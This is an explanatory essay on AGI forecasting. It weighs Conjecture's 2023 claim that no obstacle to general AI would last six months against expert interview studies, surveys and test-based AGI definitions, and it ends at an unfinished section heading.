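# Can experts name the remaining obstacles to general AI, and how fast are those obstacles expected to fall?

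## The claim that no lasting obstacle to general AI remains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess, and may do it far better than any person. People have long argued about how far off AGI is, and much of the argument concerns obstacles, which are things that general AI seems to require and that current AI cannot do, or cannot do well enough. Experts may be able to name the obstacles without knowing how long any of them will last. In February 2023 Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, published a short post that treated naming the obstacles and predicting how long they would last as one question, and its readers began to separate the two.

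People disagree about what counts as AGI. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its Astra model in September 2026. By some older definitions AGI came several years earlier, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came early. He separates generality from level of intelligence, so that a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, and the first language models as general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole Internet before it can reason. Since the remaining obstacles are whatever separates present systems from a chosen definition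 of AGI, the two would name different obstacles, and Agüera y Arcas might well name none.

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can handle examples it wasn't trained on. No programmer writes the rules the network learns, which is one reason researchers struggle to predict what a new network will be able to do.

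A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this narrow-looking task is special because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, data or parameters without changing the basic method. Removing an obstacle by scaling takes money and time but no discovery, so people who expect a lot from scaling tend to expect obstacles to fall quickly.

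### What Conjecture claimed

In *AGI in sight* (2023), Conjecture gave AGI a "significant probability" of arriving in less than five years, or before February 2028, but put no number on that probability. It warned readers to treat its views as biased and acknowledged that it had not gone deeply into the reasoning behind them.

The supporting argument was historical. Five years earlier, Conjecture wrote, it had seen many obstacles on the path to AGI, and a run of advances had followed. The copy of *AGI in sight* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six kinds:

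- agents, meaning systems that choose actions in games and other environments (Agent57, Gato, DreamerV3)
- models that work with images or sound as well as text (Stable Diffusion, Whisper, CLIP)
- just about every language task (GPT-3, ChatGPT, Bing Chat)
- manipulation of people, for which Conjecture named no system
- robots (Boston Dynamics' machines, DayDreamer, VideoDex, RT-1)
- superhuman performance at just about any task for which someone defines a benchmark, that is, a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems

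Conjecture's central claim was that it had no obstacle in mind that it expected to last more than six months "after efforts are invested to take it down". (The original sentence has one negative too many and literally means the reverse, but readers took it as intended.) Conjecture then asked anyone with a technical understanding of current AI to comment if they thought there were still major obstacles that AGI companies could not reliably overcome with their resources, but not to say what those obstacles were.

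The list of advances is weaker support than it looks. It includes only obstacles that Conjecture considered overcome, so it doesn't show how many others saw no progress over the same five years. Readers also disputed individual entries. Several thought robotics was progressing much more slowly than language, and Conjecture added three of its four robotics examples only after a reader suggested them. The benchmark entry drew the sharpest criticism. One reader called it painfully overstated, and another pointed out that researchers choose problems where they think AI has a chance of beating people, while employers still pay humans for many measurable tasks that AI cannot do.

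### The replies

Some readers answered in the form Conjecture had requested, saying that obstacles remain but giving no details. One of them added that machine-learning researchers have strong preferences about which problems to work on, so the papers that attract attention may have little to do with progress on the real bottlenecks. Gabriel Alfour, one of Conjecture's founders, promoted that comment so that others could vote to show they agreed.

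One critic was more specific and would bet that ten authors sampled from ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR or AISTATS, four machine learning research conferences, would name more than ten well-defined, not entirely overlapping obstacles. The critic also did not want anyone to think that Conjecture's view was common in the field. The critic proposed no stake or judge and set a low bar, since eleven obstacles would be barely more than one per author, and they could overlap considerably. The critic would very probably have won. Another reader soon linked to Carla Zoe Cremer's interviews with experts, which had already produced such a list.

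Winning would not have settled much, though. A second commenter replied that the conference authors would be right about what the bottlenecks were but wrong about how fast they would fall, because most researchers know their own specialty, feel how slowly it moves, and have no picture of the whole field. Someone else supported this with a story about computer scientists working on language, who had just watched ChatGPT do things they had considered unsolvable in the near future and now feared for their department. The story is an example of experts misjudging speed, but it covers one department in the part of AI that was then moving fastest, so it is weak evidence about robots.

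The thread's best evidence on speed came from a commenter who expected AGI in eight or nine years but still thought Conjecture's six-month limit absurd. DeepMind's AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach the level of a human professional at Go. DeepMind worked for at least three years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before publishing the version that made it famous. OpenAI needed at least two and a half years to bring its system for the video game Dota to professional level, on a restricted form of the game. All three teams were large, well funded and focused, and they took between three and six times as long as Conjecture's limit allows. The commenter conceded that computing power and research speed had improved since, and that none of these projects had its whole company working on it. But the problems were also tightly constrained and suited the methods of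 the day, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the remaining obstacles.

Readers who agreed that obstacles existed gave very different estimates of how long they would last. One expected the remaining research hurdles to take about three years. Another, who forecast AGI in roughly ten years, did not think the obstacles were hard enough to delay it by decades. A recent graduate in machine learning named robustness to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning situations unlike anything in the training data, and predicted that it would remain unsolved for more than twenty years, citing self-driving cars. Another reader saw several large obstacles and thought the field might solve them as early as the following week. But this reader would naively have expected researchers to have solved them by 2020, and so said they did not know how long it would take.

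### The case for silence

Conjecture gave no reason for asking people not to name obstacles, but its defenders did. One argued that naming obstacles is pointless if you are wrong about them, and helps someone build a dangerous technology sooner if you are right. Defenders also answered the obvious objection that anyone trying to build AGI will run into the obstacles anyway. They said that people often fail to recognise what they keep running into, and that stating a problem clearly can be a large part of solving it. Another reader sketched how the harm might happen if AGI requires overcoming every obstacle in a finite set and each researcher can think of only some of them. Researchers working alone would each solve a few and then slowly discover the rest, but once they pooled their lists, they could work on all of them at once.

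This argument is serious if one shares Conjecture's fear of AGI, and it does not depend on the six-month claim being true. It is stronger for an obscure obstacle than for one that many conference papers already discuss. Carl Feynman, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, saw at least one obstacle, knew of no good work towards solving it, and kept it private. Feynman revealed it after somebody else had published a long post about it, when secrecy no longer served a purpose. The obstacle was the "agency overhang", which concerns the ability of AI systems to act towards goals on their own.

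When people don't name the obstacles they see, it is harder to find out whether Conjecture was right. One commenter complained that the request made for an unhealthy environment for working out what is true, since it allowed people to disagree but not to explain why. A count of those who disagree can establish that informed people think obstacles remain. Nobody can tell from that count whether ten people have the same obstacle in mind or ten different ones, or notice when one of them is overcome. Some readers suggested compromises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI in about four years and hoped to be wrong, asked people to send him their obstacles privately and promised never to use them to advance AI. Another reader proposed a closed community in which people could speak freely, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, pointed out that a forum anyone can read is not closed.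 A list deposited with a trusted third party, to be opened on an agreed date, would have addressed most of both sides' concerns.

### Four claims in one sentence

Conjecture's sentence invites a single yes or no. It is easier to assess as the answer to four questions, which call for different evidence:

1. Can people who know the field name any remaining obstacles?
2. Are those obstacles well defined, and distinct from one another?
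3. Will each of them fall within six months of serious effort?
4. Is the list complete?

Whether experts can name the remaining obstacles is the easiest part to test, since a few interviews would be enough. Conjecture did not need to deny that they can, because it could have listed many obstacles itself and still maintained that each would be gone half a year after someone tried to overcome it.

Defining an obstacle well is harder. A good definition would let two people who disagree about AI examine a system and agree on whether it had overcome the obstacle. "Lacks common sense" fails that standard. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* uses this difficulty to make an argument close to Conjecture's. It says that fifteen years earlier, people thought AGI was distant because machines could not do basic image recognition, play Go or StarCraft, understand sentences whose pronouns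 take common sense to interpret, or assist programmers. Machines could now do nearly all of these things, and what remained was "intangibles", such as computer programming that is actually good. The writer took the need for the word "good" as a sign that nobody could name a real barrier any more. It might equally be a sign that people can see the barrier but have not yet built a test for it. Obstacles should also be distinct, for the more practical reason that one fix may remove ten of them if they are all names for the same underlying weakness.

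A single obstacle that lasts through more than six months of serious effort would refute the claim that none can, but no number of quick successes would prove it. Even if the six-month limit holds, it doesn't give a date for AGI. Ten obstacles that researchers can work on at the same time would be solved within six months, while ten that must be solved one after another could take five years.

Conjecture had the least support for assuming that it knew of every obstacle. Its statement covered only the obstacles it had in mind, none of which it listed, and others may become visible only after earlier ones have fallen. Conjecture also wrote that no one knows how to predict AI capabilities, and that nobody had foreseen many of GPT-3's. People who can't foresee what a model will be able to do will also struggle to foresee everything it will fail at. Conjecture held that general AIs already existed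 and were merely not powerful enough to count as "True AGIs", but it didn't define that term. One commenter asked whether an AI would qualify through better scores on the same tests, long-term memory, goals of its own, or superhuman ability at everything, and the list of remaining obstacles depends on the answer.

Conjecture counted its six months from the point when "efforts are invested", but did not say what kind of effort starts the count. In the same post, it wrote that LLMs make things up constantly and that no one knows how to prevent this at scale. Conjecture treated this as a safety problem, but it is reasonable to call it an obstacle to AGI too, because a system that invents figures cannot do an accountant's work. Developers had already spent well over six months on it by February 2023. If that work counted as serious effort, the claim was false on the day it appeared. A defender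 could reply that it did not count, but could say that about any obstacle that persists. After a success, a defender could also start the count at the final push and ignore the years before it.

The claim needs a defined starting point, and one commenter suggested one by asking whether the obstacles would survive six months if companies put a billion dollars into each. The six months could be counted from the day the spending on an obstacle began. Even then, the money might not speed up the work. Another reader observed that bottleneck problems are often short of serial time, meaning that the steps have to follow one another and extra staff cannot do them all at once. Companies also rarely spend this way. They pay for the next model, and an obstacle shrinks or persists as a side effect, so there is no particular day on which someone set out to remove it.

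## What samples of researchers name when asked

In 2023 a critic offered to bet that ten conference authors could name more than ten obstacles to general AI. An earlier study had already partly answered whether they could. Between 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, interviewed 25 experts about what deep learning could not do. They named 40 limitations, which she published in 2021.

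### Cremer's 25 experts

Cremer picked interviewees by hand because she wanted a wide range of arguments and did not try to measure how common each one was. She divided possible interviewees by discipline, rank and employer. Within each group she approached people who had given a relevant talk, written on the subject, or worked for an organisation that studies or tries to build human-level AI. Fifteen of the 25 were machine-learning researchers or computer scientists specialising in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven of the 25 were professors and three were PhD students.

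The interviewees were a fairly close-knit group. Most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and already knew the idea of human-level AI, partly because Cremer preferred people who had spoken about it in public or whom other interviewees had recommended. Several women but no men declined to take part, which left a sample of almost entirely white men.

Every interviewee was asked to consider the limitations of deep learning with respect to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cremer defined HLMI as a system, or several systems together, that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than the one in a well-known survey of conference authors, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cremer acknowledged that no such tests existed,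 but saw some advantage in this because each expert could choose which cognitive skills to judge deep learning by. This freedom also produced a very mixed list, which included adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a network, and the lack of conscious perception.

The interviews lasted between 30 and 60 minutes. Cremer asked what deep learning would never be able to do, whether success at image recognition shows that networks understand concepts, and whether the interviewee saw limitations that others seemed to miss. She also asked why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion sections of scientific papers, which any leading LLM can now draft. She adapted her questions to each interviewee, so she did not ask philosophers about adversarial attacks or machine-learning researchers about child development.

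Questions like these invite people to name limitations, and all 25 did, including those who expected deep learning to succeed. The length of the list is therefore good evidence that experts can name obstacles, but it is a poor measure of how much those obstacles worried them.

The list also gives a rough estimate of how many obstacles ten people would name, which can be compared with the number in the bet. At least one of the 25 interviewees named each of the 40 limitations. Ten interviewees drawn at random would include that person with probability 10/25, or 0.4, so they would name at least 0.4 × 40 = 16 limitations on average. The true average is higher if several people named the same limitation. Cremer kept each expert's own terms and warned that some entries might be the same problem under different names. But even if the 40 entries came down to 28 distinct problems, ten people would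 still name more than eleven on average. Authors from machine-learning conferences are a narrower group than Cremer's and would probably repeat one another more. The critic still looks fairly safe on the number, but the bet might have failed on the condition that the obstacles be well defined.

### Five questions behind the disagreement

Cremer's interviewees disagreed about how many limitations there were and how difficult they would be to overcome. Optimists, who thought HLMI was more likely and would arrive sooner, stressed how much progress had come from more data and computing power. They found it plausible that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries. Pessimists thought essential ideas were probably missing, and often reasoned from what they knew about animal intelligence. One told Cremer, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere." When pessimists said that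 deep learning lacked an insight such as grammar, optimists thought either that deep learning could acquire it or that intelligence did not require it.

Cremer then looked for issues that both camps used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

- **Abstraction.** Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively? Optimists thought that networks find useful ways to represent their surroundings without relying on human preconceptions. Pessimists thought that networks do not really abstract and that this limits what they can do.
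- **Generalisation.** Should the way networks handle new examples inspire optimism? Optimists were impressed by how well trained networks do on test data. Pessimists replied that deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new feature it has to deal with.
- **Causal models.** Does a system need compact models of what causes what in its environment, and can deep learning build them? The optimistic reading is that deep learning can build such models or that a system can manage without them. On the pessimistic reading they are necessary and deep learning will not produce them.
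- **Emergence of planning.** Is training in a complex enough environment sufficient for long-term planning to develop? Optimists thought that reasoning and planning might emerge with scale. Pessimists rarely believed that data and computing power alone would bring new skills.
- **Intervention.** Does a system have to learn by acting on a complex, real environment, and does deep learning support that? An optimist can hold that networks will learn this way or will not need to. For a pessimist the need is real, and experience of the real world is slow and expensive to collect.

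Experiments could largely settle the questions about generalisation and planning. Cremer suggested that pessimists set the tasks that would change their minds and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. Disagreements about causal models and intervention are harder to settle because each combines two questions: whether deep learning can supply the ability and whether general AI needs it. Two people could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about the second question. So someone can drop an obstacle from their list because they decide it was never necessary, even if the technology hasn't changed.

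Readers who discussed the study on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed in their own answers to the five questions. The person who shared the study there was fairly confident that abstraction, generalisation and causal models would not be major problems, but much less sure about planning and intervention, because the data they require seemed hard to get. Another reader thought deep learning could plan but could barely generalise beyond its training data. A third was certain that deep learning alone would never plan or build causal models.

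### What became of the list

Cremer finished interviewing just before OpenAI released GPT-3, the 2020 language model that persuaded many people of the power of scaling. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and early advocate of scaling, pointed out the timing soon after the study appeared and called some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete". Gwern's example came from an optimist who had expected incremental work, such as training a certain kind of network on code from the website GitHub, to lead all the way to superintelligence. Gwern found the choice of network quaint but thought the optimist was right about code. Gwern complained that the pessimists' remarks were still current, and assumed they would now repeat them more loudly and angrily.

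Cremer replied that the study was meant to make readers engage with whichever position they did not hold. She wrote that no interviewee's position had depended on a few papers alone, so a year of progress would not clearly favour either side, and that both sides had relied partly on worldviews nobody could yet falsify. She also confirmed that the experts had been neither loud nor angry. This is a good defence of the interviewees' seriousness, but it makes the list less useful for forecasting. If people's positions do not depend much on particular limitations, overcoming those limitations will not show who was right.

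In 2023, a reader who had come from the argument over Conjecture's post wrote that most of the barriers on Cremer's list had already been overcome, and gave grammar as an example. Grammar is about the easiest example to choose, so the claim needs a check that doesn't depend on which entries someone picks.

Cremer and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge made the list easier to check by turning the limitations into 34 milestones, each with a one-line definition. They published the milestones in *Canaries in Technology Mines* and again in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). The sample here is nine milestones, taking every fourth one in the printed order, starting with the first. The milestones came without tests, so the verdicts are judgements about what leading AI systems do in ordinary use in late 2026.

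| Milestone | Ability required | State in late 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Detect causal relations in data and generalise from them | Partly overcome | Models can design an experiment and carry out a standard causal analysis. How well they do with data unlike anything in their training is disputed. |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Break tasks and objects into parts, and those into smaller parts | Overcome for tasks | Coding agents divide up and finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. |
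| Disentanglement | Pick out the components of an observation, and recognise and recombine them elsewhere | No agreed test | Models recombine familiar things on request. The term also concerns how a network represents them internally, which users can't see. |
| Grammar | Construct and decompose sentences correctly | Overcome | LLMs write long, complicated sentences without mistakes. |
| Uncertainty estimation | Represent and consider different types of uncertainty | Partly overcome | Models can give sensible probabilities when asked, but still state falsehoods with confidence. |
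| Flexible memory | Store and retrieve knowledge for use in new tasks | Partly overcome | Agents write notes and search them later. The network itself normally stays fixed once training ends. |
| Active learning | Learn and explore in self-directed ways | Partly overcome | Agents look things up and try things out during a task, but keep little of what they learn beyond their notes. |
| Generating valuation functions | Work out at once how to judge situations under new rules | Largely overcome | An LLM can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and assess a position without retraining, though not always well. |
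| Conscious perception | Experience the world from a first-person perspective | No agreed test | Researchers do not agree on what would count as evidence. |

By this count, three of the nine obstacles have been overcome or nearly overcome, four have been partly overcome, and two cannot be scored. Progress on the list has been substantial, but the reader who thought in 2023 that most of the obstacles were already gone was premature.

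Nine entries are a small sample, and another starting point would have given a somewhat different picture. Starting from the third entry would have included mathematical reasoning, which has been overcome as completely as any obstacle on the list, since AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026. Starting from the second would have included learning efficiently from small amounts of data, which Joscha Bach thinks is still missing. Starting from the fourth would have included both visual question answering, which models now do routinely, and continual learning, on which experts remain divided.

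Several of the partial verdicts depend on how well a system must perform to pass. Cremer's definition of HLMI requires only the performance of an average adult, and average adults are not especially good at estimating uncertainty either. A model that does this less well than a statistician may already meet Cremer's standard. This ambiguity makes the bet's condition that obstacles be well defined hard to apply. The milestones have definitions, but two people could apply the one for causal reasoning to the same system and disagree about whether it had passed.

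The list is also relevant to Conjecture's six-month limit. Cremer's interviewees acknowledged that many of the limitations they named were already getting significant attention from researchers, but considered the problems insufficiently solved. Flexible memory is still only partly solved more than six years later, and its commercial value is so obvious that someone has very likely made a serious effort to solve it.

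Some entries may share a cause. Today's systems, for instance, fall short on both flexible memory and active learning because they keep so little of what they experience. Cremer and Whittlestone tried to map such connections by drawing arrows from each ability to the others it might make possible. The abilities with the most outgoing arrows were flexible memory and the ability to form discrete, abstract, symbol-like representations. They expected flexible memory to help with learning from changing data, continual learning and learning how to learn. They thought symbol-like representations might underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory itself.

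Networks have since gained grammar and mathematical reasoning, while memory has lagged behind. Perhaps networks now have something like symbols and memory needs a further ingredient, or perhaps grammar and mathematics never depended on symbols in the way the map showed. The mismatch is not very surprising, since the two researchers drew the map themselves, without a panel of experts, and presented it as one of many possible maps. But it does suggest that people who can list missing abilities may still be unable to predict the order in which AI will gain them.

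### Gates's 97 interviews

The people in the bet would mostly have been ordinary machine-learning authors, not the people Cremer interviewed. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers who were much closer to that group. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Their estimated median age was 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students, and 57 worked in the United States.

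Gates chose whom to invite at random, but reported a very low response rate and thought it had tilted the sample towards friendly people. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people who already care about the subject. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers eleven early interviews, describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates also set out reasons to worry about long-term risks, so the interviews were partly attempts to persuade.

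Gates asked about very general systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, with an AI chief executive and an AI scientist as examples. This is more than most definitions of AGI require. Gates first recounted the progress of deep learning since 2012, mentioned GPT-3, and described the money and talent going into the field, then asked whether and when such systems would come. That introduction probably encouraged people to say yes, although Gates also said that progress might hit a limit and need a new paradigm.

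At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that AGI would happen. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. (The figures total more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer.) Twenty-one people said only that AGI would never happen. Another nine said this but also estimated when it might happen. Gates's team checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests they changed their minds while talking.

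Researchers who said AGI would never happen most often explained that they could not see it happening on the basis of current progress. This is a judgement about where the field is heading, not a specific obstacle that a later system could be shown to have overcome. Some sceptics evidently had specific obstacles in mind, because the project advised people who talk to such researchers to be ready to discuss why the technical challenges of present systems might not last. It also recommended bringing examples, since some interviewees did not know what AI could already do. An obstacle they named may already have been overcome before the interview.

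The answers were also not very firm. Gates asked 58 of the participants whether the conversation had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said it had. The share would probably have been lower across the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. Still, five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The analysis had weaknesses too, since one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody checked all of that work. These problems matter little for the finding that most researchers expected AGI eventually, but they matter more for the dates, which many participants seem to have worked out for the first time on the call.

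Neither study is equivalent to the ten-author bet. Cremer asked the right question but hand-picked the respondents, while Gates surveyed a largely suitable group about dates and risks. Asking Cremer's question of people chosen by Gates's method would have been inexpensive and settled the critic's side of the argument within weeks.

### A vote on scaling

Larger surveys usually collect less detail from each person. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field that included a survey. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

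Presumably most of the roughly 360 respondents behind this figure see serious obstacles ahead, and people often cite it as evidence that experts do, but it doesn't show what the obstacles are. A respondent who thinks AI needs a body would give the same answer as one who thinks it needs a better memory and that bodies are irrelevant. If a company built a system with an excellent memory, nobody could work out from the survey how many of the 360 should change their minds.

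The vote doesn't show how soon researchers expect the obstacles to fall, either. A researcher could call scaling alone unlikely to succeed whether they expect the missing idea next year or next century. Someone could vote with the 76% and still believe that six months of inventive effort would overcome every remaining obstacle. Even Conjecture's claim is compatible with the majority view, since Conjecture did not say that the work on obstacles would consist only of scaling.

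The phrase "current approaches" is also a problem because its meaning changes as the field does. If developers add a new training method to a large language model and it then learns something it could not learn before, some people will call this scaling and others will call it the missing new idea. The survey is useful for checking the impression that most researchers expect scaling to be enough. Learning more than that would require respondents to say what they think is missing.

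### Estimating how many obstacles nobody named

A good list of obstacles may still be incomplete, and completeness was the weakest part of Conjecture's claim. In principle, researchers could estimate how complete a list is with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

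Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two panels of experts work independently. The first lists 8 obstacles, the second lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second panel has therefore found 5 of the first panel's 8, or 62.5%. If it is just as good at finding all the other obstacles, then its own 10 are 62.5% of the total, and the total is 10 / 0.625 = 16. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

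estimated total = 8 × 10 / 5 = 16

Together the panels have named 13 different obstacles (8 + 10 − 5), which leaves an estimated three that neither panel has named. The estimate is very rough because the lists are so short. If the overlap were four instead of five, the estimated total would rise from 16 to 20, and with six it would fall to about 13.

The calculation assumes that the panels are independent and that every obstacle is equally easy to name. Experts who read the same papers violate both assumptions, which makes the overlap between panels too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose there are 30 obstacles, but the research literature discusses only 16 of them and both panels draw on that literature. Panels choosing freely from all 30 would share only two or three obstacles on average (8 × 10 / 30 ≈ 2.7). Because both choose from the same 16, they share about five, and the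 formula gives a total of 16, which leaves out the 14 obstacles that the literature doesn't discuss.

Differences in vocabulary have the opposite effect. If the panels used different names for two of the five shared obstacles, their lists would appear to share only three, and the estimate would rise to about 27. Cremer's list would be vulnerable to this because she kept each expert's wording. She noted that representation appears to overlap with variable binding, the ability to attach symbols to what a network has learned. Cremer and Whittlestone thought the same of analogical reasoning and applying knowledge from one field to another.

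Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. It can't be applied to Cremer's interviews by treating the 15 computer scientists and machine-learning researchers as one sample and the ten other interviewees as the second, because she published the limitations without saying who named them. Even if she had, the result would be hard to interpret, because she asked the two groups different questions, which would reduce the overlap however many obstacles exist. Comparing her list with later interviews, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, has another problem, because the method needs the population to stay the same between samples and several obstacles on her list have been overcome since 2020.

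For these reasons, a number from such a calculation deserves little weight. The direction of the error is more useful: the calculation can make the lists look more complete than they are, because two groups of machine-learning researchers may name nearly the same obstacles only because they attend the same conferences.

### Do specialists miss the whole?

Gates's interviews give some support to the objection that specialists misjudge how fast the field as a whole is moving. Participants who worked on natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language, were among those least inclined to expect AGI soon, and none of them put it within 50 years. They worked in the fastest-moving part of AI, and they said this in early 2022, about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

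This evidence is limited because dividing 97 people by field leaves small groups, and because Gates asked about replacing all jobs, which rapid progress in language does not guarantee. Interview participants who expected AGI sooner also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. That is the opposite of what one would expect if deep involvement in research simply made people pessimistic. However, the h-index varies a lot between fields, so this pattern does not prove much either.

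Narrow expertise does less harm when the task is to name obstacles, and it can even help, because a developmental psychologist will think of things that a roboticist would not. Cremer and Whittlestone recommended mixed panels for this reason, but warned that machine-learning researchers may overstate the importance of their own areas and that people outside computer science often don't fully know what current systems can do. The resulting list may be badly ranked or include abilities that AI already has, but others can correct it by testing the entries. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested following the interviews with a survey of a much larger group to see which entries were widely accepted.

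Specialists are more likely to do lasting damage by leaving obstacles out. Some obstacles belong to no one's speciality, such as getting abilities that work well separately to work together on a job that lasts for weeks. Carl Feynman's agency overhang may have been another. Few papers cover such obstacles, so both of the imaginary panels would probably miss them. Giving an AI system the whole job and seeing where it fails would be better than interviewing ten more conference authors, which would not help much.

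## Lists of missing abilities drawn from tests

Besides interviewing experts, researchers can list the abilities that general intelligence requires and test an AI system on each one to find where it falls short. An obstacle found this way comes with a test, so anyone can check later whether a new system has overcome it, which was hard to do with Cremer's list. Like interviews, though, this method can't reveal a missing ability that nobody thought of.

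### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to use tests to list the abilities AI lacks. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. This definition is based on a person's mental abilities, not the work people do, and leaves out physical skills. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, one of its most persistent critics, and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture.

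Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that has shaped most of the major IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis. They gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues made each ability worth 10% of the total, divided it into narrower ones and supplied sample tasks. To test memory storage, a model might be asked to recall a grocery list from earlier in the day. To test one part of reasoning, it might have to sort cards by an unstated rule, told only whether each choice is right.

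| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
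| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not do. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

The eight abilities on which GPT-5 lost points may reflect fewer than eight obstacles. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) concludes that the remaining problems with reasoning are probably due to poor visual perception (Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition). On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against 88.9% for people. On IntPhys 2, which involves judging whether a video is physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing. The top models also scored 15 to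 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were described in text instead of shown as pictures.

If they are right, the table counts one weakness several times. Poor vision would explain five of the six points GPT-5 lost on visual processing (the sixth was for generating images), three of the six it lost on working memory, and two of the three it lost on reasoning. That makes ten points, as many as GPT-5 lost on memory storage.

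### What a total can hide

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, so a system with a zero on one cannot score more than 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for 100%, while Khoja and Hiscott use anything above 95% as their threshold. To pass even the lower threshold, a system must earn more than half the points on every ability. In memory storage, it would need points from at least two of the three parts, which are linking pieces of information (four points), remembering stories and events (three), and word-for-word recall (three).

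Hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, matter much less for reaching the threshold. Avoiding them is worth four points, and GPT-5 got none. A model that hallucinated as often as GPT-5 could still score 96%.

The weights for narrower skills are odd too. Planning counts for one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

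*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* offers a different total, which penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable number, p:

average = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the score on one ability, as a fraction of full marks. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. GPT-5's ten scores give 57% at p = 1 and about 49% at p = 0.5. When p is zero or less, a single score of zero makes the result zero. The proposed measure combines the results for every p from −1 to 1, and GPT-5 gets 24%.

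This corrects a real fault, but probably overcorrects. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90% from the ordinary average and only a little over a third from the new one. The paper's supporting evidence was that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. But by April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the same puzzles, far more than the new measure would allow any model with a zero. No single formula is likely to be right, because the damage from a missing ability depends on the job. A system that forgets everything overnight can still prove a theorem in an afternoon, but it would be bad at managing an office.

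### Should people be the template?

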